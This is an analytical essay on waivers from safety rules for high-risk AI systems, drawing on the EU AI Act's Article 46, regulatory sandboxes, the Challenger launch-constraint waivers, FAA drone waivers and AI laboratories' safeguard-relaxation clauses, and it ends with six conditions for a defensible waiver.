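Article 46 of the AI Act lets a national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces rules for products on sale, authorise a specific high-risk system before its provider has completed the conformity assessment. Under the text reproduced in activemind.legal's *Article 46*, the provider must justify its request with exceptional reasons concerning public security, the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. Cost and competition from a rival's earlier launch are not valid reasons. The authorisation applies only in that authority's country and lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues, although the Act sets no maximum length.

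Article 46 allows a provider to sell a system before finishing its assessment, but the system must still comply with the Act. The authority may grant a provider's request only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. For most listed uses, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself, so the authority's conclusion may be a more independent check than the postponed assessment.

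The authority must inform the Commission and the other member states of the authorisation, and they have 15 days to object. If any of them does, the Commission consults the country and companies concerned, then decides whether the authorisation is justified. If it isn't, the authority must withdraw it. Article 46 gives the people affected by the system no right to object.

In an emergency, such as an imminent threat to someone's life, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system before it is authorised, provided they request authorisation during or soon after its use. If authorisation is refused, they must stop at once and discard all the results. That could be difficult in a composed system. Matches from a police search tool may already have entered a case database and changed another program's ranking of suspects, so the police would need logs of the calls between components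 to find everything they have to discard.

For AI inside products such as medical devices, only the exceptions in the product's own safety law apply. Because the high-risk duties haven't begun, providers have had no reason to use Article 46, and nobody knows how readily authorities will grant waivers.

### How a sandbox differs

In a regulatory sandbox, a provider develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision, for a limited time and according to an agreed plan. A sandbox normally comes before sale and gives no right to sell, unlike Article 46, which allows an unassessed system into ordinary use. Participants who follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined for infringing the Act, but they remain liable for damage to others. The authority can stop the tests if it finds a serious risk that nobody can adequately reduce.

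A sandbox suits a composed system whose tier is in doubt, because the provider can connect the parts and measure their effective capability before anyone decides between a narrower scope and a waiver. At the end of the sandbox, the provider receives a report that can speed up a later conformity assessment.

### The Challenger launch constraint

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated, traced the accident to a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the booster's segments, and the second was meant to hold if the first failed.

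By December 1982, tests had convinced NASA's booster managers that the second ring in these joints might not seal once pressure rose, so they reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. The programme's rules required most subsystems to survive one failure, but NASA waived that requirement for the joint in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Glynn Lunney, a senior manager involved in the approval, later testified that he had assumed the second ring would still work most of the time. The waiver didn't mention that assumption.

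In June 1985, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, opened a nozzle joint from a flight two months earlier. Hot gas had eroded the first sealing ring by 0.171 inches, against a predicted maximum of 0.090, and had damaged the second. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster project manager, then placed a launch constraint on all later flights. Under NASA's definition, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to think it wouldn't occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for every flight, including six in a row before Challenger's last launch.

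Mulloy told the Commission that the constraint meant showing, before each launch, that the latest damage was "within our experience base". Each damaged ring from a safe flight enlarged that base. The Commission's flight table records heat, erosion or escaping gas at the O-rings on five of the six flights made under the waivers. Managers treated these further signs of the defect as support for the next launch because the shuttles had landed, a practice that Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, called "a kind of Russian roulette".

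Six safe flights were weak evidence. By the formula for a run of trials with the same result, they are compatible with a 39% chance of disaster per flight. Even all 24 earlier shuttle flights are compatible with a chance as high as 12%. The formula also assumes similar conditions, but Challenger's joints were at about 31°F, and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F. The night before the launch, managers looked at temperatures only for the flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. The Commission included the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

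The same person imposed the constraint and waived it. NASA's rules required managers to report constraints to the next level up, but the Presidential Commission found that officials at the two highest levels did not know about the constraint or the six waivers. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although engineers were still working on a solution. The system listed the problem as closed five days before the accident, which Mulloy called an error. As a result, Challenger flew with no record of a constraint or a waiver. NASA's safety organisation might have noticed, but the Commission concluded that it had become ineffective since the Apollo programme.

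The case is limited evidence against waivers. Refusing them would have grounded the shuttle and prevented this launch, but the waived problem was not exactly the one that destroyed the shuttle. The constraint came from damage to a nozzle joint, while the joint that failed was a field joint, which connects two booster segments. NASA's tracking report for field joints recorded no such constraint. A single disaster is also not enough to tell how often waivers end badly.

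The NASA managers may not have broken any rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, examined three of the most disputed decisions and found them "completely in accordance with NASA rules". If Vaughan is right, stricter obedience wouldn't have helped, because the waiver process itself let a manager renew a waiver on the grounds that the previous one hadn't led to disaster.

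### Drone waivers that require equal safety

American drone rules are a more favourable example of waivers. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) permitted routine commercial flights by drones weighing less than 55 pounds, but not at night, over uninvolved people or beyond the pilot's sight. The agency could waive these three restrictions for an operator who showed that a flight would be safe under stated conditions.

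By September 2020 the FAA had issued 175 waivers for drone flights over people. According to its *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021), none of the holders had reported an injury on the ground or property damage above $500. The FAA had also issued more than 4,000 waivers for night flights, and it says operators conducted those flights safely. It then wrote general rules that made most of these waivers unnecessary. Pilots who fly at night now need training and a flashing light on the drone that is visible for three miles, and the night waivers ended on 17 May 2021.

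If all 175 holders accurately reported whether they had accidents, the upper 95% bound on the share of such waivers that lead to an injury is 1.7%. That is much stronger evidence than six shuttle flights, but the FAA doesn't say how many flights each holder made, so an operator that flew once counts as much as one that flew every day.

Section 927 of a 2024 law lets the FAA waive drone rules even if those rules don't provide for waivers. Under FAA's *Implementing Section 927 Waiver Process for Certain Unmanned Aircraft Operations* (2026), the applicant must show that the operation wouldn't adversely affect safety or would be as safe as the rule requires. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that applicants for flights beyond the pilot's sight must show how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. In November 2026 the company Skyways received the first waiver for such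 flights over the high seas, to inspect a pipeline on the way to a Shell platform, according to AIN's *FAA Grants First High-seas BVLOS Waiver to Skyways* (2026).

The FAA asks for a replacement safeguard before the flight, whereas NASA accepted the safe return of earlier flights. The FAA also decides on requests from outside companies, and its public register, *Part 107 Waivers Issued*, lists each waiver's holder, the rule waived and the expiry date.

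The drone system has weaknesses too. FAA's *Waiver Trend Analysis* found that many applications were two sentences or shorter, too brief for the agency to assess the risk. In 2023 GAO criticised the agency for lacking clear guidance on how it reviewed requests. The newer waivers also omit the public comment period and the proof of public benefit that the FAA's older exemption process requires. FAA's *Section 927 Waivers* says the safety analysis is identical.

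Waivers can also become so common that they replace the rule. The FAA's approvals for flights beyond the pilot's sight rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. These figures include exemptions and air carrier certificates as well as waivers. Congress required a general rule by 7 December 2026, but it was still under government review on 3 December, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). A regulator that has granted the same permission thousands of times should have enough evidence to write a rule, as the FAA did for night flights.

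For AI systems, how far a waiver can rely on operating experience depends on the kind of harm. Drone crashes are visible and usually small, so experience accumulates quickly. A hiring tool's mistakes are also frequent enough to count, if someone looks for them, and a few months of monitored use could support a renewal. Severe misuse of the break-in system might be rare and hard to detect, so a month without known misuse would be weak evidence of safety. A waiver for that system should rest on safeguards tested in advance.

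### Relaxation clauses in laboratory frameworks

Some AI laboratories' safety frameworks include a waiver. These frameworks require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability, but let the company relax those safeguards if a competitor doesn't match them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows this if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

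The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar clause. It said the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed the same capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation. Laboratories revise these documents often, so a rater should check the version in force on the day of a decision.

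Both clauses are waivers, because the model stays as capable as before. OpenAI's promise to announce any change is a real protection, and the requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the competitor's limits how far they can fall. But the company that wants the relaxation also decides whether to grant it, and neither clause sets an expiry date. Every company can also argue that relaxing its own safeguards adds little risk. If five developers each do so because the others' models are already dangerous, attackers gain five models with weaker safeguards to choose from or combine.

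### One borderline product, decided both ways

Suppose the high-risk duties are in force, and a company sells a tool for ambulance services. Callers waiting for a dispatcher leave a recorded message describing their problem. The tool transcribes each message and highlights phrases such as "not breathing", and dispatchers can read the transcripts and choose whom to answer first. Annex III covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls. The company says highlighting is preparatory work, but the rater suspects it amounts to classification. A flood then brings one ambulance service far more calls than its dispatchers can answer. The service wants the tool within days, but the company needs three months to complete a conformity assessment.

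**A narrower scope.** The company changes the tool so that it releases a transcript only after a dispatcher has answered the call and decided how urgent it is. The service can use the transcripts for its records, but they can't affect which calls are answered first. The rater confirms that nobody can switch the delay off and approves the tool in the lower tier. The narrowed tool doesn't shorten the queue during the flood.

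Six months later, the service connects the transcripts to another company's program that decides which patient gets the next available ambulance. The delay still works, but the transcripts now influence a high-risk decision, so the tool loses its exemption in this configuration. Under the approval, connecting the tool to any program that ranks calls requires a new rating. The service must have the combined system assessed before using it, and probably counts as its provider. If the service removes the connection, the tool is still approved for keeping records.

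Under a waiver, the authority instead treats the original tool as high-risk, confirms that it meets the substantive requirements, and authorises it for 90 days on the condition that an employee reads every unhighlighted message within two minutes. Suppose the tool misses 4% of life-threatening calls, or 20 out of 500. If the employee catches 18 of those, two callers wait too long.

In the sixth week, the service connects the tool to a program that sends callers without a highlight to a recorded advice line before the employee reads their messages. All 20 callers now wait too long, although the highlighting tool is unchanged. The waiver doesn't cover this arrangement because the authority authorised a specific system whose safeguard was a human reader. The service must disconnect the program or request separate authorisation for the combination, with a new safeguard.

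When the 90 days end, the company may ask for an extension, arguing that no disaster has happened. The authority should ask how many calls the employee caught that the tool had missed. If the employee caught 18 in 500 calls, that is evidence that the tool needs the safeguard.

During the flood, the waiver is the better decision because the narrowed tool can't help with the queue and people could die if there is a delay. In normal conditions the service can wait three months, so the company should either narrow the tool or finish the assessment.

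### Conditions for a defensible waiver

An authority should refuse a waiver unless the request meets all six of these conditions, with one exception under the first.

1. The need is urgent. The applicant names the harm that waiting would cause and explains why a narrower version couldn't prevent it. Urgency matters less if the applicant proves that the replacement safeguards are fully equal to the waived duty, as the FAA requires, because the public then bears no extra risk.
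2. Someone independent decides. The decision-maker didn't build the system, doesn't gain from an early release, and must inform a second body that can object.
3. Compensating safeguards do the work of the waived duty. An evaluator tests them before the system goes into use, and a record of earlier luck doesn't count.
4. The waiver expires on a fixed date. Any renewal needs fresh evidence, including every near miss, and a developer that keeps asking for renewals should narrow the system or meet the duty.
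5. The authority publishes the system's true tier, the waived duty, the reasons, the holder and the expiry date. It can withhold details that would help an attacker.
6. The waiver doesn't transfer to a composed system. It covers one named configuration, and anyone who connects that configuration to something else owes every duty that applies to the combination.
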